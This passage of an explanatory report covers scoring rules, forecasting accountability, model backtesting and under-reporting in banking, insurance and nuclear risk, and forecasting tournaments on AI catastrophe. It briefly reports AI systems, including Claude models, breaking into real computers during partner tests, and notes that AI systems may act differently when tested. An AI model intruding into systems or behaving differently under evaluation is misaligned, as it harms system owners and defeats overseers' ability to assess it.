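By her own estimate, saying 10% will give her a better score 70% of the time, because she gets 0.01 instead of 0.09 when there is no accident. But she gets 0.81 instead of 0.49 when there is one, and over many questions these losses outweigh the gains. In general, misreporting worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between what she says and what she believes, here 0.2² = 0.04. The rule is called "proper" because she gets her best expected score by saying what she believes.

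Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the plain distance, without squaring, she would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying zero. Because lower scores are better, she would have an incentive to report no risk even though she believes there is one.

Proper scoring rules also have limits. Someone who believes a risk is 2% and reports zero makes her expected Brier score worse by only 0.0004, so the rule gives people little incentive to report small probabilities honestly. A prize for the top of a leaderboard can also undo the incentive, because winning may depend more on a few lucky extreme forecasts than on a good average. Scoring also can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to receive the score.

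### Ten months of forecasting

From August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, compared the two kinds of accountability. The experiment had 1,850 participants and as many as 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time until the answer was known.

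The team gave forecasters 90 minutes of training in skills such as finding base rates and reviewing past mistakes, then randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. The outcome group received Brier scores as questions closed. The process group received a monthly score. Half of it was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising often and following news links, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The hybrid group's evaluation weighted accuracy and process equally. A comparison group had no accountability.

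| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of its comments that led the reader to revise |
|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 0.41 | Not reported |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The project used a version of the Brier score that gives values twice as large as the one above, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. The group with no accountability may not be comparable to the others because the team recruited it separately and didn't train it. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since some untrained forecasters with outcome accountability scored 0.27, but the separate recruits may have differed in other ways.

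The comparison among the other three groups is much stronger because assignment was random. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group then pulled ahead. That fits the idea that standard methods help beginners but later discourage them from learning anything new. Feedback could also explain the later gap, since the outcome group got scores about three times a month, while the process group got them monthly and didn't know exactly which behaviours counted.

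In every group, people who reported using the training guidelines more were also more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to report using them but was less accurate than the others, possibly because its members put some of their effort into looking diligent.

Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Forecasters from another part of the tournament read comments without seeing who had written them, and they were most likely to revise their forecasts in response to comments from the process group. About 85% of the revisions prompted by comments from any group improved accuracy, and the improvements were similar in size across groups. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their comments persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's.

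These forecasters found out within weeks or months whether they had been right. When the outcome won't be known in time, as with an estimate of how likely a future AI system is to seize power, an employer can judge only the reasoning.

### Frequency, size and repetition

How people revise their forecasts can give some indication of how good they are at forecasting, even before the outcomes are known. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 forecasters over four years of the same tournament. They measured how often people revised, how far they moved each time, and how often they re-entered the same number.

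Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, re-enters 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. Her frequency is three, because the measure counts the first forecast but not the repeat. Her two revisions were 20 and 36 percentage points, so their average size is 28 points. One of her four entries was a repeat, so her rate of confirmation is 25%. Leaving a forecast untouched doesn't count as a confirmation.

Atanasov and colleagues calculated these measures on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Forecasters who repeated their forecasts more often were slightly less accurate, but this difference mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for intelligence and similar traits.

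Small revisions were associated with accuracy mainly because good forecasters started closer to the right answer and had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions. Forecasters who revised often started no closer to the right answer than anyone else, but they improved as the question went on.

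It is less clear whether the forecasters reacted too little or too much overall. The simulation suggests they reacted slightly too little. A second test compared how much forecasts moved with their initial uncertainty, and found too much movement in everyone except those who made small revisions.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold in fields where a single event can change everything, such as clinical drug trials. AI may be partly like that, since one test of a new model can reveal an ability nobody had seen before. Atanasov and colleagues also cite research on company forecasters whose small adjustments to a statistical model's output made it less accurate, perhaps because the forecasters made them mainly to show that they were paying attention.

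### Why a reputation can discourage revision

The tournament gave forecasters a clear reason to revise their forecasts when they learned something. In most jobs, other people see a revision long before they see the outcome, and they use the revision to judge the person who made it.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over time while others try to work out how able she is. Able managers have better private information, so they can act on it more boldly. A new manager who wants to look able therefore overreacts to what she learns. Later, a big change would suggest that her earlier information had been poor, so she adjusts the investment too little. Caring what others think of her ability is enough to produce this pattern, even if she doesn't dislike risk and isn't on a lopsided bonus scheme.

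Concern for her reputation can give an expert a reason to keep a published estimate even if she privately knows it is wrong. To illustrate how strong this incentive can be with invented numbers, suppose good judges reverse a published estimate 10% of the time and poor judges 30% of the time, and an observer thinks the expert is equally likely to be either. If she reverses the estimate, the observer's confidence that she is a good judge falls from 50% to 25%. If she keeps the estimate, it rises to about 56%.

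If important new evidence has come out and the observer knows about it, good judges might reverse 60% of the time and poor ones still 30%. A reversal would then raise the observer's confidence that the judge is good to 67%. Revising hurts someone's reputation mainly when the audience can't see why they revised. Publishing the evidence along with the new estimate would help, though a company may have commercial or security reasons not to.

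If the model applies to AI, newcomers would announce large changes of mind after every new system, and established figures would hardly change their stated views. Both might still judge the evidence more accurately in private, because the model describes what people do to impress others. The 1989 experiment suggests that private views can come to match public ones, since people who expected a particular audience also shifted their private notes.

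### Excuses after a failed prediction

Even when a prediction can be checked against the outcome, experts don't always accept that they were wrong. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared how far experts changed their beliefs after a failed forecast with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, experts generally set their probabilities as though their own view were certainly right and the rival view wrong.

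To see why that is a mistake, take an expert who is 60% confident in her theory. The theory gives an event an 80% chance, and the rival theory gives it 20%. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, but she says 80%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence in the theory should fall from 60% to about 27%. An expert who wants to avoid that can use several defences, which appear in the summary of Tetlock's book or in Tetlock and Mellers's chapter:

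- The prediction was right but the timing was off.
- It very nearly came true.
- An outside shock that nobody could have foreseen got in the way.
- The forecast depended on a policy that nobody adopted.
- People acted on the warning and so prevented the disaster.
- It was bad luck, and the less likely thing happened.
- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.

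Forecasters' explanations for why a prediction seemed to fail can be valid. Tetlock and Mellers consider an analyst who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five. It collapsed in 1991, and they ask whether the analyst should count as wrong when most experts were much further off. They also point out that people still argue over whether warnings about the Y2K computer bug were exaggerated or prompted the repairs that prevented the damage.

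Using a defence only when it helps one's own view is a better sign of bias. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their preferred theory, but embraced such claims when they needed to rescue a failed prediction. Both tendencies were stronger in those who preferred simple, settled answers. An expert who says a predicted disaster almost happened should be equally willing to say that one of her successful predictions almost failed.

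Writing down a deadline and the conditions in advance makes several of the defences harder to use. The right-mistake defence is different because it rests on confusing an estimate with a decision rule. A 5% chance of a bad enough outcome can justify expensive precautions, but the severity of the outcome is no reason to put the chance at 20%.

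## What happened when risk models in banking, insurance and nuclear power met outcomes

Tetlock's experts could choose among excuses partly because nobody had defined a failed prediction in advance. Bank regulators set such a definition for trading losses in the 1990s, so a large bank now gets a numerical test of its trading-risk model every day. Insurers that cover hurricanes may wait a decade for a comparable test, and most reactor builders will never see one of their designs melt down. Companies in all three industries can lose a lot of money if their models are wrong. Their records are some evidence of whether high stakes lead companies to revise their models when outcomes are frequent, occasional or very rare.

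### A daily test for banks

Large banks describe their trading risk with a figure called value-at-risk. A one-day, 99% value-at-risk of $50 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use a multiple of this figure to set the bank's minimum capital, which is funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The bank makes the estimate itself, and because capital is expensive, it gains from a low one.

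The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a check on this. Every quarter, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days in the past year on which it lost more than its model had estimated. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in a year of about 250 trading days. Four or fewer exceptions have no consequences. At five or more, the regulator normally raises the multiple, and at ten or more it presumes that the model is faulty.

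The table compares an accurate model with one whose estimates are too low, so that losses exceed them on 3% of days. The likelihood ratio shows how strongly each count favours the view that the estimates are too low.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if the model is too low | Likelihood ratio | Capital multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.5% | 3.8% | 0.2 | 3.00 |
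| 5 | 6.7% | 10.9% | 1.6 | 3.40 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 15 | 3.65 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 11.6% | over 100 | 3.85 |

Five exceptions are weak evidence against a model, and seven are strong evidence. Even with 250 outcomes a year, the test often misclassifies models. About 11% of accurate models will have five or more exceptions, and about 13% of the faulty models in the table will have fewer than five. That second figure rises to 44% when losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days, which is still twice as often as they should.

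The Basel Committee decided that an imperfect penalty was better than none. A bank with five to nine exceptions pays the higher charge unless it can show that its model is sound, and it must document and explain every exception. The Committee acknowledged that ten exceptions during a market upheaval might share a cause, just as the four intrusions by Claude models all came from one partner's tests. But it said regulators should accept this excuse only in extraordinary circumstances.

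The later rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still start the penalty at five exceptions, and they also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model, even if the bank never admits that the model was wrong.

The backtest mostly counts bad days without measuring how bad they were. Colliard (2015) gives the example of Goldman Sachs, whose models implied that in August 2007 it had suffered several "25-sigma" losses in a row, each 25 standard deviations from the average. Under those models, one such loss should occur every 10¹³⁵ years. A few such losses would not have put a bank over the limit of four exceptions.

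### Banks that shaded their own models

A bank benefits immediately from a low estimate of its risk, while any penalty comes months later. A bank that is short of capital may find this worthwhile, because it needs relief now and may be in better shape when the penalty comes.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tests for this pattern in 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so losses should still exceed that figure on 1% of days. If such losses become more common after a bank's capital falls, the bank has probably been reporting figures that are too low.

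The banks' models overstated risk in calm years and greatly understated it during the financial crisis. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the banks should have averaged 0.63 exceptions per quarter. They averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The overall average, 0.54, was close to the expected figure because these errors offset each other.

Because the crisis surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the figure was 4.35. By their rough calculation, a bank with capital one standard deviation lower was understating its value-at-risk by about 20%.

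The weak banks may instead have had worse models, which failed just as their capital ran down. To separate this explanation from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used the penalty that starts at five exceptions. A bank with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters would probably face the regulator's scrutiny anyway, so it had less to lose by reporting a low risk figure. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The difference is large, but the first group had only 24 observations, and a bad model could also explain several recent exceptions. The link with capital is stronger evidence, and Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger sample.

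In 2007 Germany began to let banks use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to calculate capital requirements. Large banks moved to this system one group of loans at a time, as regulators approved the models. This allows a different kind of test, because for a while two banks could be lending to the same company while only one of them could hold less capital by giving it a low probability of default.

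*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these pairs. For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22–29% lower when it affected how much capital the bank had to hold. Actual losses and interest rates on those loans were similar or higher. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew how risky the loans were when they priced them. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. These banks seem to have had a better estimate than the one they reported, unlike the managers in the housing-bubble study, who apparently believed their own optimism.

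It would have been hard to catch the German banks by watching for suspicious revisions, because Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a borrower's reported probability of default when an existing loan moved to the new system. Much of the problem came from new loans. In 2010, the models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. A bank's estimates could therefore have become less accurate overall even if it had revised none of its old ones.

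Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for bias without waiting for loans to default. Several banks often share one large loan, and the biggest banks in the United States report their risk estimates to regulators. Plosser and Santos compared 15 banks' estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default, and the gap could reach a full percentage point. The same bank also reported lower estimates when its own capital was lower, so the pattern can't be fully explained by some banks always being more relaxed about risk.

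Disagreement alone is much weaker evidence of bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often disagreed about the risk of the same loan, but only a few gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest. Honest lenders using different methods might produce that result, but they would have no reason to become more optimistic whenever they ran short of capital.

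Overall, banks' reported value-at-risk responded to outcomes, rising considerably during the crisis, as one would expect from models that use recent market data. But the banks under the most financial pressure reported the least reliable estimates. A shortage of capital raises the benefit of a low estimate (b in the earlier notation for personal bias) when accuracy matters most to everyone else.

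### Hurricane losses and insurance prices

Before Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, most insurers priced hurricane cover largely from past claims. Those claims came from a fairly quiet period, when fewer people lived on the coast. A few firms had begun to sell catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers. Many insurers largely ignored these models. Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion and bankrupted around ten of them. Within a few years, most large insurers were using the models.

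This changed the structure of the risk model as well as its numbers. Insurers made the change partly to survive. Those with business concentrated in Florida had seen competitors disappear, and the remaining insurers had to convince regulators and rating agencies that they could pay for the next storm.

Another large revision followed the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. The modelling firm RMS had based its hurricane frequencies on the long historical record, but in 2006 it switched to a five-year forecast that drew on the judgement of hurricane scientists. Its estimates of annual losses rose by about 40% in Florida and along the Gulf coast. No major hurricane (category 3 or above) then made landfall in the United States until 2017, though weaker storms such as Ike and Sandy were very expensive. The forecast may have been reasonable when RMS made it, but a sharp increase after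 two bad years deserves as much suspicion as an estimate that never changes.

Insurance prices can rise after a hurricane even if insurers don't think hurricanes have become more likely. A big loss uses up their capital, so they can offer less cover, and customers bid up the price of what remains. In the late 1990s, the economists Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell studied 25 years of US contracts for reinsurance (insurance for insurers). They concluded that shortages of capital explained more of the changes in price than revised estimates of expected losses did.

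An insurer could double its prices without changing its risk model, or it could revise the model but be unable to charge more because of competition. The need to stay solvent was an important reason insurers adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew. It is hard to tell whether they would have adopted them as quickly for accuracy alone, because the storm made the old method look both inaccurate and financially ruinous.

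### Nuclear estimates after Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers need to know how likely a meltdown is before one happens, so they calculate the probability from the reliability of a plant's parts. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, and the backup fails once in 10. Multiplying these rates gives damage to the reactor core about once in a million years. Engineers add up many such sequences of failures to get a total. The multiplication is correct only if each failure rate accounts for the failures before it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so systems meant to back each other up failed together.

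The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first major study of this kind, WASH-1400, in 1975. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the study put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) recounts that many experts received the study badly. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Commission's preferred contractor, had called such predictions "charlatanism" and lost the contract. In 1978 an official review group found that the new safety studies didn't sufficiently emphasise their uncertainty. The Commission conceded that the overall figure was unreliable.

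In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident didn't discredit the method, and there was some justification for this. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a stuck valve, and got worse because the operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had identified an important way that accidents could happen, even though nobody could confirm how likely it was. Later official studies updated the models but, as Downer notes, kept the premise that the probability of an accident can be calculated.

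Serious nuclear accidents have been far more frequent than calculated probabilities implied. Before Fukushima, people often quoted a rate of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and the French manufacturer Areva put core damage in its new design at one in 1.6 million. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) cites historical estimates ranging from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600. The rate depends partly on whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, counts as one accident or three.

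Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013), in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, compare a typical calculated rate of one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years with an observed rate of one in 1,450. Over the roughly 14,500 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by 2011, the calculated rate implies 0.29 core melts and the observed rate implies ten.

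This comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, because it judges calculations for established designs partly by accidents in early and experimental reactors. If the industry has learned from its accidents, the old rate is too high for today, but the evidence for learning is mixed. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes an analysis of a broader set of events that each cost more than $20 million. The frequency of these events fell substantially after Chernobyl in 1986 and then stayed about the same.

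### Keeping or revising the estimate after Fukushima

Nuclear risk calculations remained credible even after accidents that they had made look almost impossible. Downer argues that this happened because people described each accident in a way that let the experts "disown" it. People treated Windscale, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as exceptions, and he thought the same was happening with Fukushima.

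Defenders of the calculations can treat an accident as an exception by arguing that the tsunami was bigger than anything the plant was designed to withstand, that Japanese regulation was unusually weak, that staff had broken the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the fault. Some of these arguments may be right. Downer himself points out that an amateur who measures water boiling at 98°C should suspect the thermometer before the physics. Fixing a fault also reduces the risk.

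Anyone who says that the tsunami exceeded what the Fukushima plant was designed for is admitting that the risk model left out or underestimated a path to harm. Assessors who missed one such path may have missed others, so repairing that one plant doesn't restore confidence in the rest of their calculations. Weak regulation and broken rules also cause accidents, so a probability that applies only to a plant where everyone behaves as intended is a poor guide to the risk at real plants. As Downer argues, even if the original calculation was correct and Japan was extraordinarily unlucky, the accident should still have reduced people's confidence in the calculation.

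Downer's evidence that confidence survived is less convincing. He notes that the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction rose from 547 before the accident to 558 by early 2012, and that US regulators licensed new reactors. But these decisions don't show whether anyone had revised their estimate of the risk, because a government might raise its estimate and still prefer nuclear power to coal.

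In later work, Downer discusses how arguing that accidents are tolerable can also protect the industry's credibility. This argument concerns the severity of accidents rather than their probability. He warns against treating all such arguments as deception, since knowledge about complex systems is often ambiguous and people can sincerely reach convenient conclusions. Operators' financial stakes are mixed, because they can lose a plant worth billions but many countries have laws that limit what they must pay to the public.

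Some risk analysts revised their estimates. In 2012, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque calculated that Fukushima had raised the risk of a core melt somewhere in the world during the next year by a factor of ten. Their result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. In a model with a constant accident rate and equal weight for every year, going from nine core melts to ten raises the estimate by only about 11%. They used a model that gives recent years more weight, so a new accident changes the estimate much more.

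Simpler models of nuclear accident risk assume that accidents are independent of one another, but in a 2014 paper Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that this assumption failed once they included less serious accidents. That was the reason for choosing a model that reacts strongly to one accident. The risk estimate from such a model also falls quickly if the next few years are quiet, and someone who trusts the longer record will think it overreacts in both directions.

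Analysts can also combine the engineers' calculations with the historical record, an approach that Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, describe. One version treats the calculation as though it were a certain amount of experience, namely a accidents in b reactor-years:

revised rate = (a + accidents observed) / (b + reactor-years observed)

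Suppose an analyst trusts the calculated rate as much as a real record of 1 accident in 50,000 reactor-years. After ten accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, her revised rate is 11 in 64,500, or about one in 5,900. A more sceptical colleague starts with the same calculated rate but gives it a tenth of the weight, equivalent to 0.1 accidents in 5,000 reactor-years. After the same accidents, his revised rate is 10.1 in 19,500, or about one in 1,900. Their revised rates differ by a factor of three because they disagree about how much experience the calculation is worth, and they cannot settle that by looking at the accidents alone.

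### What a few quiet years can rule out

Suppose a new technology has been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe. If the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of three quiet years is (1 − p)³. To find the highest value of p that the quiet years leave plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

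Three quiet years rule out only an annual probability above about 63%. Ruling out 1% a year would take about 300 quiet years, and 0.1% about 3,000. Over long periods, n quiet years rule out annual probabilities above roughly 3/n.

The nuclear industry can gather evidence faster by pooling data from many reactors. Even so, confirming a rate of one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years would take about 150,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 340 years with the around 440 reactors in operation.

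Under Bayes' rule, quiet years should still lower an estimate a little. If an observer thinks annual risks of 10% and 1% are equally likely, three quiet years should reduce her confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to about 43%.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged his company to give operators clearer instructions. The warning didn't reach Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake in March 1979.

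Analysts estimate risk from how often near misses happen and the chance that one becomes a disaster. Suppose an industry has 20 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The annual risk is then about 2%. The industry can check the number of near misses fairly quickly by counting, but the chance that one becomes a disaster is much harder to check. If that chance is really 1 in 50, the annual risk is about 33%, even though the count of near misses would be the same.

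The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed near misses since 1979. Its analysts enter the equipment that failed in a real event into a risk model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given those failures. This makes good use of what happened, but the probability still comes from the kind of calculation that the Fukushima accident gave reason to doubt.

Near misses can be used to estimate the risk of disaster only if they develop in the same way as disasters and the chance of one becoming a disaster is known and fairly stable. If a safety campaign eliminated many minor faults but left the rare, dangerous ones, the number of near misses would fall by much more than the risk. Reports can also increase because staff have become more willing to make them. And near misses often share causes, which is why Escobar Rangel and Lévêque couldn't add less serious accidents to their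 data as if each were independent evidence.

### Which of these methods could work for AI

Some AI failures are frequent enough for a backtest. A developer could predict how many times per million conversations users will get past a safety filter, then count. A bank's backtest works even though its portfolio changes every day, because it tests the bank's method of estimating risk. A developer's method could be tested the same way across several generations of models, even if AI systems change quickly. Somebody would have to define a failure in advance, and an outsider would have to be able to check the count.

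Comparing banks that shared a loan is a method that would also work well for AI. If several organisations assessed the same AI system, regulators could check whether those with more to gain from its release consistently reported lower risks. This wouldn't show which estimate was right, but it could reveal a bias without waiting for a disaster. The German banks' experience is a reason to check the first assessment of each new system as carefully as any revision of an old one.

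AI companies have a conflict of interest similar to that of banks. When a company's risk estimate determines whether it needs expensive safeguards, the company benefits from a low estimate, and may benefit most when it is short of money or behind a competitor. A regulator can penalize a bank for unreliable estimates by requiring more capital, which would also cushion the losses if the estimates proved too low, but no amount of capital would compensate for an AI catastrophe that killed a large part of the population.

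Nuclear methods transfer less well to severe AI risks. Engineers have failure rates for valves and pumps from many thousands of tests, but nobody has comparable rates for the barriers that would stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe. An AI system, unlike a valve, may also behave differently when it is being tested. AI companies already have near misses to count, including systems that broke into real computers during tests, but they lack a defensible estimate of the chance that such an event would become a catastrophe. That chance could change with every new model.

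## Forecasting tournaments on AI risk

There are no failure rates from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants an estimate has to ask people for one. The largest systematic attempt to do this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy. The two groups didn't agree, although according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction should have led them to agree on good estimates.

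### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the tournament had four stages and rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first worked alone, then in teams that kept superforecasters separate from the others. The two groups exchanged arguments only in the later stages. The institute also tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

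The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

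People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which a tournament about AI can't do much to settle.

### Paying people to predict each other

A proper scoring rule can reward an honest forecast only after the outcome is known, so it is no use for a question about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people to predict each other's forecasts instead. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer she comes to predicting the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully and report what they find, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of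 the truth.

The method can fail if she expects anything else. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they have all settled on the same answer, none of them has a reason to switch, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. They therefore win the same prize if they all answer zero without thinking as they do if they all model the question seriously.

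As a remedy, Karger and colleagues suggest making sure everyone knows that at least one forecaster, say Anna, always works hard. Bob and Charlie can then match her only by working hard themselves. The remedy also requires everyone to believe that forecasters who work hard will reach the same answer, which is plausible for next month's oil price. But specialists who have studied AI risk for years and superforecasters who have studied it for months disagree. A forecaster who knows this can win by learning what the other group tends to say, even if she thinks that group is wrong.

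A formula based on Karger and colleagues' model shows how far the prize can pull a forecast away from an honest one. Suppose a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average forecast, with weight π, which depends on the prize. She does best by submitting

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

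If a forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, she expects their average to match her own estimate, so she reports what she believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She submits (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4%. A bigger prize would move her closer to 2%.

Private information causes a similar problem. If a forecaster has read something that the other group hasn't, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That argument works for a public article in an uncommon language, but not for confidential test results that an engineer has seen at an AI company. Outsiders have almost no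 chance of finding those results, so she would earn more by leaving out the most useful thing she knows.

In a randomised experiment, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make forecasts in early June 2021 about the end of that month, on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Some competed for $100 prizes based on what happened. Others competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A control group knew that nobody would score them. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel.

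People who expect their forecasts to be compared with those of good forecasters seem to try about as hard as people who expect them to be compared with real outcomes. But participants in the experiment were trying to match superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, and so had a reason to be accurate. No panel with that incentive exists for questions about 2100.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But people often guess what others think by starting from their own view, so someone whose view is already close to the median will guess the median well whether or not it is right. The result therefore does not establish that the best judges of the risks think they are low.

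### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the tournament's results in the International Journal of Forecasting as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the lack of movement is puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. That risk is lower for forecasts about 2100 than for forecasts about 2024, because forecasters who are badly wrong about 2100 will probably never find out.

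In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Both findings fit the earlier model of motivated belief, in which a belief moves further from the evidence as the cost of being wrong (c) falls.

The findings also fit other explanations. Someone can reasonably expect ordinary progress for two years and disaster within eighty, and people who already think this are more likely to become proponents of AI risk. They may overestimate others' concern because they spend their time with people who share it. There is also less evidence about more distant outcomes, so the questions on which forecasters were least likely to be embarrassed by the answer were also the ones on which honest people had the most room to disagree. To separate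 the effect of delayed feedback from that of weaker evidence, researchers would have to vary how soon people learn the answer while keeping the evidence the same. The superforecasters were also no more likely than the specialists to get feedback on their forecasts for 2100, so the lack of feedback could have kept their estimates low.

Different starting points may explain much of the result without any bias. Suppose a specialist gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) and a superforecaster gives it 1% (odds of 1 to 99). They hear a new argument and agree it should double the odds. The specialist goes to 2 to 3, or 40%, and the superforecaster goes to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Both have changed their odds by the same factor, but the gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 38. The superforecaster would need arguments that multiply the odds by 33 to reach the specialist's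 original 25%.

This explains why people who reason well may fail to converge, but not why so few of them changed their forecasts at all. To have so little effect, the arguments must have been either already familiar or undiagnostic, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, a writer can produce a clever story about how an AI system might escape human control whether or not one ever will.

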